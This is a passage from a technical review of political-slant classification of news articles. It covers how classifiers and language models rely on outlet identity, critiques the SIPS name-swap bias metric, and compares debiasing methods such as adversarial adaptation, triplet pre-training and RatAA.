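| Baly and colleagues, BERT | Mostly outlet ratings | 79.8% | 36.8% | 93% |
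| Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa | Site ratings | 96.9% | 80.4% | 35% |
| *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, RoBERTa | Party of the politician who shared the article | 83.1% | 76.9% | 19% |

The drop in performance is smallest where the labels don't come from the outlet. This fits the theory, but three studies with different tasks and numbers of outlets can't establish it. Politicians' sharing also depends partly on the outlet, since Democrats and Republicans prefer different ones. The last drop may also be due to chance, since each figure is an average over five splits and a difference at least that large would arise about 14% of the time if there were no real effect (p = 0.139).

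### Twelve outlets are a small sample

Baly and colleagues' 1,200 test articles provide less evidence than 1,200 unrelated articles would. Articles from one outlet resemble each other, so a classifier will often get most of them right or most of them wrong. A hundred articles from one newspaper are therefore much less informative than one article from each of a hundred newspapers.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

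D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of articles per outlet and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results are within an outlet. If ρ is 0, the articles are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, the classifier gets all of an outlet's articles right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of articles by D gives the number of independent articles that would be equally informative.

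Baly and colleagues don't report accuracy for each outlet, so the true ρ is unknown. If it is 0.3, then

D = 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and 1,200 / 30.7 ≈ 39.

The test has an effective sample size of about 39 independent articles. At that size, the standard error of BERT's accuracy on the source-disjoint split is √(0.3675 × 0.6325 / 39) = 0.077, or 7.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 52%. With only 12 outlets, an exact interval would be somewhat wider.

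This range includes the majority baseline, so the experiment doesn't establish that BERT would do worse than the baseline on new outlets in general. But the fall from the random split is too large to dismiss. On the same assumption, the interval for the random split runs from about 67% to 92%, well above this range.

Adding more articles from the same outlets would barely help. With 1,000 articles from each of the 12, a test set of 12,000 would provide about as much information as 40 independent articles, one more than before. Spreading the original 1,200 over 120 outlets, with ten articles each, would raise that to about 324. Anyone building a test set should therefore focus on finding more outlets.

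Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that having many articles from a site doesn't eliminate errors in classifying it. They combined RoBERTa's predictions for each site by majority vote, which should cancel out random errors. The vote was right for 85% of sites, compared with 69% for always choosing the more common label, but it was still wrong for a significant number of sites with over 1,000 articles.

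Aksenov and colleagues had even fewer outlets. Their test set contains ten publishers, and all 215 far-left articles come from one of them, so the 40% recall they report for that label shows only how one classifier handled that publisher. They wanted to repeat the test with different publishers held out, but some labels had too few publishers. Their most accurate classifier chose the correct label out of five for 45% of articles, compared with 34% for labelling every article centre-right.

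### Holding out whole datasets

Zhou and colleagues recommend that dataset builders collect articles from a wide range of original news sites and, if possible, label each article separately. Training, validation and test sets should share no sites or dates. They also advise builders to train a simple word-based classifier before releasing the data and examine the words it relies on. On FakeNewsNet, another dataset, such a classifier reached about 78% accuracy from titles alone, compared with 81% for BERT using the whole article. The words that best predicted unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", so the classifier had mostly learned to detect celebrity gossip.

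They also advise researchers to test on several datasets. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, did this for slant with ten datasets, including news articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. They trained each classifier on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out a different one each time.

BERT's average F1 score was 0.759 on the datasets it had trained on and 0.494 on those left out. DeBERTa V3 large, a larger network, had the best average on left-out data, 0.662. It scored 0.643 on the AllSides collection when trained without that collection and 0.890 when trained with it.

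A held-out dataset can still share outlets with the training datasets. Five of the ten datasets consist of news articles with labels from AllSides, so large American outlets probably appear in several of them. A classifier could learn the New York Times's habits from one dataset and use them to classify its articles in another. The 0.643 therefore probably overestimates performance on new outlets.

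Two design choices raise the score further. Volf and Simko tuned the training settings for the best score with the AllSides collection left out, and they used data from the left-out dataset to choose which version of each classifier to keep. But going from tweets to newspaper articles is a much bigger change than going from one newspaper to another, and that would lower the scores for reasons unrelated to outlets.

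They acknowledge that their final classifiers, trained on all ten datasets, may have learned the traits of particular outlets, and they did not test for this. The obvious next step would be to pool the news datasets, group the articles by outlet and hold out whole outlets for testing. The pool would contain many more outlets than the AllSides collection alone, which would make the results more precise.

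### Outlets that a language model already knows

A source-disjoint split works well for BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia and so would have been trained on few newspaper articles. It is a much weaker test of a prompted language model, whose training data may have included text from or about the held-out outlets. GPT-4o's 88% from outlet names alone suggests this is possible. Withholding the names doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model might still identify a newspaper from its text.

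One partial solution is to compare famous outlets with obscure ones. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* reports that language models rated popular and American outlets more accurately than newer, less popular or foreign ones. If a model's accuracy on single articles followed the same pattern, the model might be drawing on outlets' reputations. But articles from small outlets might also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as unfamiliar local politics, so the comparison would need to use articles on similar subjects.

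A cleaner test would use outlets founded after the model's training data ended. The model can't have learned their reputations, although its training data may include earlier work by some of their journalists. Such outlets are scarce, and the design-effect calculation implies that a test with only a handful would be very imprecise. No one appears to have published such a test or repeated Baly and colleagues' pair of splits with a 2026 language model.

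## Changing the outlet name while the article stays the same

Leaving an outlet out of the training data doesn't remove what a language model has already learned about that outlet's reputation. Researchers can still control which outlet name the model receives. In a name-swap test, they give the model the same article under several outlet names and compare its answers.

The text is identical each time, so a difference between the answers can't come from the article's subject, vocabulary or house style. It could come from chance if the model picks its answers partly at random, but researchers can have it always give its most probable answer, and then any difference must come from the name. Haroon and colleagues' experiment with YouTube titles separated names from content less cleanly, because each video got only its real channel's name, and channels choose videos that suit their politics.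 In a swap test every article gets every name, so the names have no connection with the content.

The test also needs no article-level labels, which is a great practical advantage over testing on conflict cases. If a label should describe the text alone, an article has one correct label regardless of the outlet name. A model that labels the same article left-leaning under one name and right-leaning under another must be wrong at least once, and we can tell this without reading the article.

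If a model's answer with an outlet name is compared with its answer without one, some of the difference may come from the presence of any name, rather than that particular name. For example, any newspaper's name might make the model more inclined to answer "centre". Comparing answers under two different names removes this effect, since both prompts contain a name.

### Nine names on 5,773 articles

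Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test with nine well-known outlets, three for each AllSides rating:

- left: the Associated Press, the Guardian and HuffPost;
- centre: BBC News, Forbes and CNBC;
- right: Fox News, the Daily Mail and Breitbart.

The experiment used 4,500 articles from the AllSides collection, 1,500 with each label, and the 1,273 hand-labelled articles from the SemEval competition on hyperpartisan news. Each model classified every article ten times, once without an outlet name and once under each of the nine names. The six main models were GPT-4.1 and five models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and Phi-4. Newer models have since replaced all six.

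Park and Kim asked the models to judge the political bias of the text "based on its language, tone, framing, and implicit political messages". The publisher isn't on that list, so a model whose answer depended on the outlet's name was not following the instructions. They also used each model's most probable answer, so chance had little effect on the results.

The articles kept their original wording, so a Politico article under Breitbart's name may still contain Politico's newsletter notice. A model that recognises the real publisher might discount the false name. Similarly, in a related experiment, Llama 3.3 summarised an article that carried Breitbart's name and added a note that the article seemed to come from a liberal or left-leaning source instead.

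### Measuring the shift

Park and Kim code the answers left, centre and right as −1, 0 and 1. If f(o, a) is the model's answer for article a under outlet name o, and f(∅, a) is its answer without a name, the shift is

d(o, a) = f(o, a) − f(∅, a).

A shift of −1 means that the name moved the answer one step to the left, and the largest possible shift is two steps.

Absolute sensitivity (AS) measures the size of the shifts and ignores their direction. For one article, it is

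AS(a) = (m_left + m_centre + m_right) / 6,

where each m is the average of |d(o, a)| over the three outlets in that group. Dividing by 6 (three groups times a maximum shift of 2) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Agreement coherence (AC) measures whether the shifts match the outlets' known leanings. It is the share of the three groups whose average shift is in the expected range: negative for the left group, positive for the right group, and between −0.3 and 0.3 for the centre group.

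The combined score, source-induced prediction shift (SIPS), is the root mean square of the two after averaging each over all articles:

SIPS = √((AS² + AC²) / 2).

Suppose a model labels a plain report on a budget vote "centre" when it sees no outlet name, and then gives these answers:

| Name shown | Outlet's rating | Answer | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Left | Centre | 0 |
| The Guardian | Left | Left | −1 |
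| HuffPost | Left | Left | −1 |
| BBC News | Centre | Centre | 0 |
| Forbes | Centre | Right | +1 |
| CNBC | Centre | Centre | 0 |
| Fox News | Right | Right | +1 |
| Daily Mail | Right | Centre | 0 |
| Breitbart | Right | Right | +1 |

The average shift sizes are 2/3 for the left group, 1/3 for the centre and 2/3 for the right, so AS = (5/3) / 6 = 0.28. The left and right groups pass their tests, but the centre group fails because its average shift of 0.33 is just over the limit. AC is therefore 2/3, and for this article alone SIPS = √((0.28² + 0.67²) / 2) = 0.51.

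### What SIPS hides

If Forbes had not changed the answer in this example, AS would fall to 0.22 but AC would rise to 1, and SIPS would rise from 0.51 to 0.72. The model would react to fewer names but get a higher bias score. The higher score may be justified, since the remaining shifts would match the outlets' leanings perfectly, but it means SIPS doesn't simply measure how much names affect a model.

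The bottom of the scale is odder. Park and Kim describe SIPS as running from 0 to 1, with values near 0 suggesting little response to outlet names. But take a model that ignores names completely. Every shift is zero, so AS is 0. The left and right groups fail their tests, while the centre group passes because its average shift is within the limit. AC is therefore 1/3, and

SIPS = √((0² + (1/3)²) / 2) = 0.24.

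Park and Kim acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call 0.24 the theoretical minimum. The formulas allow lower scores, though. If a model reacted only to Forbes, moving every answer one step to the right, the centre group would fail too. AC would be 0, AS 0.06 and SIPS 0.04, so the model would be rated less biased than one that ignores outlet names.

The highest SIPS that nine outlets can produce is about 0.77, not 1. A two-step shift is possible only if the answer without an outlet name was "left" or "right", and then outlets on that side can't move it any further in their direction.

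Very different models can also get the same score. In one of Park and Kim's illustrations, left-leaning names move a "centre" answer to the left, right-leaning names move it to the right, and centre names leave it unchanged. In another, every name moves the answer from "left" to "right". Both get a SIPS of about 0.74. A model that always answered "right" without a name and "centre" with one would score 0.42 without distinguishing Breitbart from the Guardian.

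AS and AC therefore have to be read separately, as Park and Kim recommend reporting them, and AC should be compared with 1/3 instead of 0. Each changed answer moves by one or two steps, so the share of answers that changed must lie between AS and twice AS.

### How far the names moved each model

| Model | AS, AllSides | AC, AllSides | SIPS, AllSides | SIPS, hyperpartisan set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
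| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.439 | 0.605 | 0.529 | 0.465 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.466 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 0.426 | 0.525 | 0.478 | 0.466 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.475 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.421 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.387 | 0.370 |

The figures in brackets are parameter counts in billions. On the AllSides articles, Llama 3.3 has the lowest SIPS, but GPT-4.1's answers changed least. Outlet names changed 27% to 53% of GPT-4.1's answers and 36% to 72% of Llama's. Even the low ends of these ranges are high, because the prompt gave the models no reason to use the outlet name.

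GPT-4.1's shifts were small but well aligned, with an AC close to Gemma's and an AS little more than half of Gemma's. Some of that AC could have come from answers that didn't change, because a model passes the centre test if its answer stays the same under centre names. A tendency to answer "centre" would also raise AC, since only a "centre" answer can move in both directions. The average shift for each group of outlets is better evidence, and Park and Kim report that it was in the expected direction for all six models.

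Using the Associated Press's name had very little effect. Park and Kim suggest this is because AllSides moved the outlet out of the centre only in 2022, so most of what the models had learned about it predates the change. If so, the models were responding to its older reputation. GPT-4o may have treated the Associated Press as neutral for the same reason.

Within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama families, SIPS rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, though GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than the full GPT-4.1. Models also scored higher after developers tuned them to follow instructions. A larger model may know better which way each outlet leans, which would raise AC, and therefore SIPS, even if its shifts were no larger. But Khan and colleagues, using a different measure, also found stronger source preferences in larger models. They found that two models built on the same version of Llama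 had markedly different preferences after different further training, so initial training alone doesn't determine how a model treats outlets.

### Which articles moved

In the hyperpartisan set, where people had judged each article, outlet names changed the labels of ordinary articles much more often than those of hyperpartisan ones. The pattern was weaker in the AllSides collection, which Park and Kim attribute to its labels being assigned by outlet rather than by article. The overall pattern would be expected if a model relies on the publisher when the text gives few signs of slant. It also fits Haroon and colleagues' finding that channel names mattered most for non-political videos.

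A less interesting explanation is that an article already labelled "right" can't move further right under Breitbart's name. Park and Kim reject this because, for three of the models, the average answer without an outlet name differed by less than 0.1 between hyperpartisan and ordinary articles. But similar averages don't rule it out, because hyperpartisan articles can lean strongly either way. A model could label half of them left and half right and still average 0, the same as if it had labelled them all centre. Comparing only articles that a model labelled "centre" without a name would settle the matter.

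### Invented outlets

Park and Kim also tried fictional outlet names. They made some by combining pieces of real names, such as "HuffGuardian" and "BreitWire", and had GPT-4.1 generate others, such as "Equity Times" and "Patriot's Chronicle". Each kind included five left-leaning and five right-leaning names.

They report a clear bias in every model they tested. Some of the effects are tiny when measured against the model's answer with no outlet named. Generated right-leaning names moved Phi-4's answers slightly to the left (−0.018 steps), and generated left-leaning names moved Qwen's by only −0.041. The table instead subtracts the average shift under left-leaning names from the average shift under right-leaning names, which cancels any effect of having a name at all.

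| Model | Gap, generated names | Gap, combined names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Small | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

All ten gaps have the expected sign, so the finding is stronger than the raw shifts suggest. A model can't have learned the reputation of "Patriot's Chronicle", so it must have responded to the political associations of the words. The combined names had a larger effect on four of the five models, perhaps because a fragment such as "Breit" also triggers associations with the real outlet.

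This suggests that naming an outlet can bias a model's ratings even if the outlet is little known. A model may have no information about a local website called the Freedom Sentinel (one of the generated names) and still rate its articles as more right-leaning when given the name.

### Looking inside the models

Park and Kim calculated a saliency score for each token in 450 articles to see how much weight the models put on the outlet's name. Saliency measures how much the model's output responds to a very small change in a token's vector. In Mistral Small, tokens in the outlet's name averaged 2.61, compared with 0.85 for tokens in the article. In Phi-4, the averages were 2.84 and 0.83.

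A token in the name therefore had about three times the saliency of an ordinary one. Park and Kim conclude that the bias comes from disproportionate attention to outlet names at the expense of the article, but these numbers can't support that conclusion. An outlet's name is only a few tokens long, and the article's hundreds of tokens include many words like "the", which would lower their average. The name might also stand out because of its position in the prompt. Putting a date or a city in the same place would show how much of the difference is specific to outlets. The name-swap results are much better evidence because they record changes in the answers.

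The evidence on summaries is also weaker. Park and Kim measured the share of people and organisations that each summary presented negatively. Adding an outlet's name to the request changed this share by an average of 16 percentage points for Mistral Small, the most affected model. But the models wrote these summaries with some randomness, so two summaries under the same name would also have differed. A slant classifier placed the summaries in the expected order, from left-leaning names through centre to right-leaning names, for only one of five models. For the other four, it rated summaries under left-leaning names further right than those under centre names.

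### Choosing between articles

A name can also affect which news people see. Khan and colleagues collected three articles on each of 3,855 events from AllSides, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and had language models choose one. They hid the outlets' names in some runs, showed them in others, and swapped them between articles in others.

Exchanging outlet names is a particularly good design because the prompt contains the same three articles and the same three names each time, and only the pairing changes. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and exchanging the names noticeably changed which articles they picked. Right-leaning articles were picked more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smaller models chose more evenly.

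Khan and colleagues measured preference, not slant, and a model could favour the BBC while classifying every article's politics correctly. Their results are still relevant to slant audits of AI news tools, because a model that recommends few right-leaning articles may be responding to the publishers rather than the content.

They also found that a model's preference for an outlet was usually similar whether it was identified by name, web address or social media handle, so replacing the name with the address would not hide the outlet's identity. Preferences sometimes differed when the handle looked unlike the name. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its name but in only 53% under the handle @apfactcheck.

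### Sources that don't fit the text

In the experiments so far, a name usually pulled the label towards the outlet's reputation. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a different effect when the source didn't fit the text. They had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contentious topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten descriptions of the source. One description gave no source, and the others named a person, a nationality or an AI model, but never a news outlet.

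Without a source, the average ratings were above 90% for every pairing of a rater with a writer. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the research, describes this as over 90% agreement between the models, but the figure is the average level of agreement with the statements. The two are related. If two models both average 95%, their ratings of a statement can't differ by more than 10 points on average. But an average above 90% doesn't mean that the models reached the same verdict on 90% of the texts.

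Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered Deepseek's average rating by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. On that topic, Grok 2's average fell by 14 points and the other two models' by less than 5. Most source descriptions had small effects. Attributing a statement to an AI, for example, changed the average by less than one point.

Ratings dropped most when the position was surprising for its supposed author. Deepseek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to follow the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) interprets these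 examples as sensitivity to whether a position fits its source, but notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't prove how it arrived at the rating.

If slant classifiers also respond to how well an article fits its outlet, a name-swap test could produce shifts away from the outlet's leaning. A mildly conservative article might look more conservative under the Guardian's name because it is unusual there. Park and Kim found some shifts in this direction, but SIPS can't show whether poor fit caused them. It would be worth checking whether they are concentrated in articles whose slant conflicts with the named outlet's leaning.

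### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the outlet-name swap on a current model, but two 2026 studies show that labels still affect how language models score a text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had recent models score identical texts with the names of AI models or people in the file name. On average, a rival company's label raised the scores from Anthropic's model by 0.28 and lowered those from Google's model by 0.18. The effect also varied widely by text, reaching 0.77 for Anthropic's model on a text about chess. An average over thousands of news articles could hide similar variation.

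The other study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), separated the label from the text's real origin. Models scored selections made by themselves or by another model, with labels that were sometimes false. Labeling a selection as the model's own raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57, while its true origin had no significant effect. The same design would suit news. Grouping articles by both real outlet and displayed name would show how much a model relies on each, and whether traces of the real outlet weaken the effect of a false name.

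*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues biased people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements, which is another reason to hide the masthead from annotators.

### Why a name is enough

An outlet's name can change a slant label only if the model associates the name with a leaning. Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested for such associations by giving three models an outlet's name and country, without any articles, and asking for its political bias. They compared the answers with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the outlets in the same order. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.85 for 27 American outlets and between 0.93 and 0.97 for 20 German ones.

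The models may have memorised published ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check or another of the study's data sources in 1.8% of its explanations. Mixtral never did, yet its correlation for American outlets was almost the same. Mixtral may still have seen the ratings, but memorisation isn't needed to explain the result, because outlets' leanings are common knowledge. In surveys that Neves and colleagues used for comparison, ordinary Democrats' ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts', and Republicans' ratings had a correlation of 0.75.

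The associations are also accurate enough for models to label outlets by name. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* reports that Llama 3 70B classified outlets as left, centre or right with 87.4% accuracy from their names, about the same as GPT-4o's source-only accuracy on AllSides articles. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size, reached 86.9%. GPT-3.5 improved when the researchers added summaries of the outlets' articles. Llama's accuracy with summaries was only 75.0%, although the researchers seem to have used a smaller sample of outlets for that test.

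Models have much less information about obscure outlets. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from their domain names, and to decline if they lacked information about a site. The models declined more often on less popular sites, and only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine. For those sites, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings. Credibility differs from slant, and experts' slant ratings seem easier for models to reproduce. Still, the gap suggests that models from different companies make the same mistakes about some outlets, so agreement between several models is poor evidence that their labels came from the article.

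Some of the mistakes were simple confusions. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A slant classifier making the same kind of error would apply one outlet's reputation to another's articles. Park and Kim's nine outlets are among the most visited in the world, so their tests can't show how often this happens with the small sites and channels that make up much of a large audit.

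## Training methods and prompts that reduce reliance on the outlet

The most direct way to keep an outlet's reputation out of a slant label is to remove whatever identifies the outlet. Researchers who train their own classifier can also change the training so that recognising the outlet helps less. Users of a commercial language model can usually control only the prompt.

### Deleting names and rewriting text

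Removing author and outlet names from articles isn't enough to stop a classifier from relying on the outlet. After Baly and colleagues removed them, BERT could still identify the publisher of four in five articles, and it scored only 36.75% on unseen outlets.

A program can find and delete bylines and newsletter notices because they have a fixed form. But house style includes a newspaper's sentence lengths, favourite verbs and usual subjects, which can't be removed without deleting the article itself.

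A language model can remove more of the style by rewriting the whole text. Desai and colleagues tested this on individual writers by asking Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the style and keep the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon each named the writer of about 41% of a set of private peer reviews before the rewriting and about 15% after. The disguise worked much less well for famous writers. Of 34 stories by authors Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. A newspaper's choice of subjects and interviewees would also survive rewriting.

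Rewriting may also remove the slant. Kennedy and colleagues had nine models summarise news articles and found that the summaries tended towards centrist framing. They used Gemini 3 Pro to judge the framing, but it also leans towards "centre" when it labels ordinary articles, so the true effect may be smaller. Anyone who rewrites articles before classifying them should have people rate the slant of a sample of both versions.

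### Adversarial adaptation

Instead of changing the articles, Baly and colleagues changed what the network learns from them. They adapted a method that Ganin and colleagues published in 2016 for image classifiers. The network has three parts: an encoder that turns an article into a vector, a slant classifier that predicts the label from the vector, and an outlet classifier that predicts the publisher from the same vector. The encoder's training minimises

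L = L_slant − λ × L_outlet.

Each loss is a number that rises as the predictions get worse. Because of the minus sign, the encoder is rewarded when the outlet classifier predicts badly. The outlet classifier is trained to minimize its own loss, so the two work against each other.

A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the outlet classifier makes it possible to train the classifier to recognise the outlet and the encoder to obscure it in a single run. The layer passes each article's vector to the classifier unchanged. When the network calculates how to adjust its parameters, the layer multiplies the classifier's training signal by −λ before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder is adjusted to make the outlet harder to recognise.

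Suppose "Mr." helps identify the New York Times. The outlet classifier learns to use it, and the reversed signal pushes the encoder to drop it from the vector. But if "Mr." also helps predict the label "left", the slant classifier pushes the encoder to keep it. The value of λ determines which push is stronger. At λ = 0, the outlet has no effect on the encoder's training. Baly and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and got the best results at 0.7.

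An encoder trained to hide the outlet from one classifier may still reveal it to another. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) therefore tests the frozen encoder with a probe, a new classifier trained on the encoder's output. If the probe predicts the unwanted attribute better than chance, the attribute has leaked. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found such a leak in models that predict a person's age. The original classifier got worse at predicting the unwanted attribute during training, but a simple probe still recovered considerable information about it. The risk is greater when the unwanted attribute is correlated with the target, as outlets are with slant labels.

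### Triplet pre-training

Baly and colleagues' other method trains the encoder on groups of three articles before it learns to predict slant. Each triplet has an anchor, a positive example with the same slant from a different outlet, and a negative example with a different slant from the anchor's outlet. All three are on the same topic. If a, p and n are their vectors and D is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

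L = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0).

The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin ε. If D(a, p) = 5, D(a, n) = 3 and ε = 1, the loss is 3. House style makes the anchor and the negative look alike, so an encoder that ignores it has a lower loss.

Both methods improved accuracy on the 1,200 articles from unseen outlets:

| Training | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy | BERT macro-F1 | BERT's left–right confusions |
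|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 32.30% | 36.75% | 0.355 | 27% |
| Adversarial | 40.57% | 46.22% | 0.439 | 5% |
| Triplet | 46.42% | 51.41% | 0.483 | 2% |

The last column gives the share of all articles for which BERT answered "left" instead of "right" or the reverse. This share equals the mean absolute error minus the share of wrong answers, because the mean absolute error counts such a mistake as two and a mistake involving "centre" as one. For untreated BERT, it is 0.90 − 0.6325 ≈ 0.27.

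The treated classifiers thus rarely confused left with right, and most of their remaining mistakes involved the centre. Answering "centre" more often would also reduce confusion between left and right, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because only about a quarter of the test articles were labelled "centre".

Triplet training recovered 14.7 of the 43 points that BERT lost when it moved from familiar to unseen outlets. Full recovery is unlikely, since much of the original score came from associating outlets with their labels. It is clearer that triplet and adversarial training help than which one helps more. Both networks did better with triplet training, but for BERT the difference was 5.2 points, less than the 8.3 points that one test outlet accounts for. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison in 2026 with a newer encoder.

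The triplets depend heavily on conflict cases, which are articles whose labels differ from their outlet's rating. Each triplet includes two articles from one outlet with different labels, so at least one of them must be a conflict case. Baly and colleagues sampled 35,017 triplets from 22,969 training articles. If conflict cases were as common in the training set as in the full collection, there were about 714 of them, and each appeared in an average of at least 49 triplets. Many may be columns by commentators whom AllSides rates separately. If so, the encoder may have learned partly to distinguish columnists from reporters.

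### Comparing articles on the same story

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *POLITICS* that a triplet matched only by topic might pull together articles with little in common, since articles on Japan's economy and on Indian troops could both fall under "Asia". They compared reports of the same story instead.

They gathered about 3.7 million political articles from 11 US outlets. A program then matched articles published within three days of each other that had similar words and mentioned the same people, places and organisations. This produced about 1.06 million groups, averaging 4.29 articles each. Liu and colleagues used them to continue the pre-training of RoBERTa with two triplet objectives:

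| Objective | Moves closer together | Moves farther apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Reports of one story by outlets on the same side | Reports of one story by outlets on opposite sides |
| Story | Reports of one story by outlets on the same side | Reports of different stories by one outlet |

The story objective is meant to discourage shortcuts. A phrase such as "for the New York Times" makes two of the newspaper's articles look alike to the model even when they cover different events, and the objective penalises that similarity.

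Each article was labelled with its outlet's slant, so the data contain no two articles from the same outlet with opposite labels. The encoder can still reduce the ideology loss by recognising the eight left- and right-leaning outlets and grouping them by side. The story objective makes this harder but does not prevent it.

The finished model, also called POLITICS, had an average macro-F1 of 67.7 out of 100 over 11 tasks, compared with 64.1 for RoBERTa. Two of the news tasks are especially informative, one using new AllSides articles, whose labels probably follow the outlet, and the other using the SemEval articles that people labelled by hand.

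| Model | AllSides | Hand-labelled articles |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.8 | 60.4 |
| POLITICS | 74.9 | 70.3 |
| POLITICS without the story objective | 75.6 | 69.5 |
| POLITICS trained to predict the side directly | 79.7 | 69.2 |

The last version replaces the triplets with ordinary training to predict the outlet's slant. It gained almost five points on AllSides and lost one point on the hand-labelled articles, which would be expected if it had become better at recognising outlets but no better at judging articles. POLITICS itself gained ten points on articles whose content people had judged, but almost nothing on articles whose content probably hadn't been judged.

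The story objective contributed little to this. Removing it slightly raised the average over the slant tasks but lowered the average on tasks about an author's attitude to a person or issue. The comparison of opposing reports accounted for most of it. POLITICS also outperformed RoBERTa by 3.6 points on congressional speeches and by 10.7 on predicting YouTube users' politics from their comments. Newspaper house style helps little with either task, so the encoder must have learned something about political language. But none of the tests held out whole news outlets, so they don't show how well POLITICS would classify articles from a new one.

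### Selecting sentences with RatAA

Chun and colleagues judged that adversarial adaptation was not enough and built RatAA, a model that also chooses which sentences to use. They reasoned that much of a news article is factual and that some sentences mainly identify the source, so a slant classifier doesn't need the whole text.

A sentence selector gives each sentence two scores for how much it should help to predict the slant and the outlet, respectively. The slant predictor receives the 40% of sentences with the highest slant scores. Training reverses the gradient from the outlet predictor's errors before it reaches the slant scores, so the selector learns to give lower slant scores to sentences that reveal the outlet.

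RatAA trains its outlet predictor without the 40% of sentences that have the highest outlet scores, which are the ones that most reveal the outlet. Otherwise the predictor might rely on an obvious cue, such as a newsletter notice, and never learn subtler ones, and the selector would then get no training signal to avoid them.

Choosing a sentence is a yes-or-no decision, which normally blocks the gradients that training needs. Gumbel-softmax avoids this by replacing the choice with an adjustable, partly random approximation during training. When RatAA classifies new articles, it takes the top-scoring sentences.

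A second version adds a uniform-output penalty. If the outlet predictor identifies the outlet with at least 80% confidence from the sentences chosen for the slant predictor, the penalty pushes the slant predictor towards a probability of one-third each for left, centre and right. The model therefore doesn't learn to associate a publisher with a label from articles that reveal the publisher.

Chun and colleagues trained both versions for a fixed number of rounds. The usual practice is to stop when accuracy no longer improves, but here higher accuracy could mean more reliance on the outlet. They then repeated their earlier tests of inserting another outlet's sentence and recovering the outlet from the frozen model:

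| Model | Slant accuracy | Flip rate, whole sentences and templates | Flip rate, style cues | Outlet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, ordinary training | 83% | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| Adversarial adaptation alone | 63% | 27% | 44% | – |
| RatAA | 68% | 4% | 15% | 45% |
| RatAA with uniform-output penalty | 63% | 4% | 17% | 40% |

The flip rates are averages over the nine outlets that supplied the sentences. HAN is the right comparison because it is RatAA's encoder.

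Adversarial adaptation alone moved the model's reliance from some outlets to others. The flip rate for whole sentences and templates from Politico fell from 41% to 12%, but the rate for those from USA Today rose from 32% to 55%. If the adversarial model also used HAN, as seems likely, its average flip rates hardly changed and it lost 20 points of slant accuracy. These averages don't support Chun and colleagues' claim that adversarial adaptation alone largely ended the reliance on source information, except for cues from centre outlets.

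RatAA did much better, though part of the improvement may come from using fewer sentences. If a model used a random 40% of sentences, it would ignore an inserted one 60% of the time. Multiplying HAN's flip rates by 0.4 gives about 11% for whole sentences and templates and 17% for style cues. RatAA's 4% for whole sentences and templates is clearly lower than 11%, so its selector seems to have learned to reject newsletter notices. Its 15% for style cues is only slightly lower than 17%. The calculation is rough, because each sentence has more influence when a model uses fewer of them. Training a version with random selection would give a proper comparison.

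The uniform-output penalty cost another 4.6 points of slant accuracy. It made the outlet somewhat harder to recover but didn't lower the flip rates.

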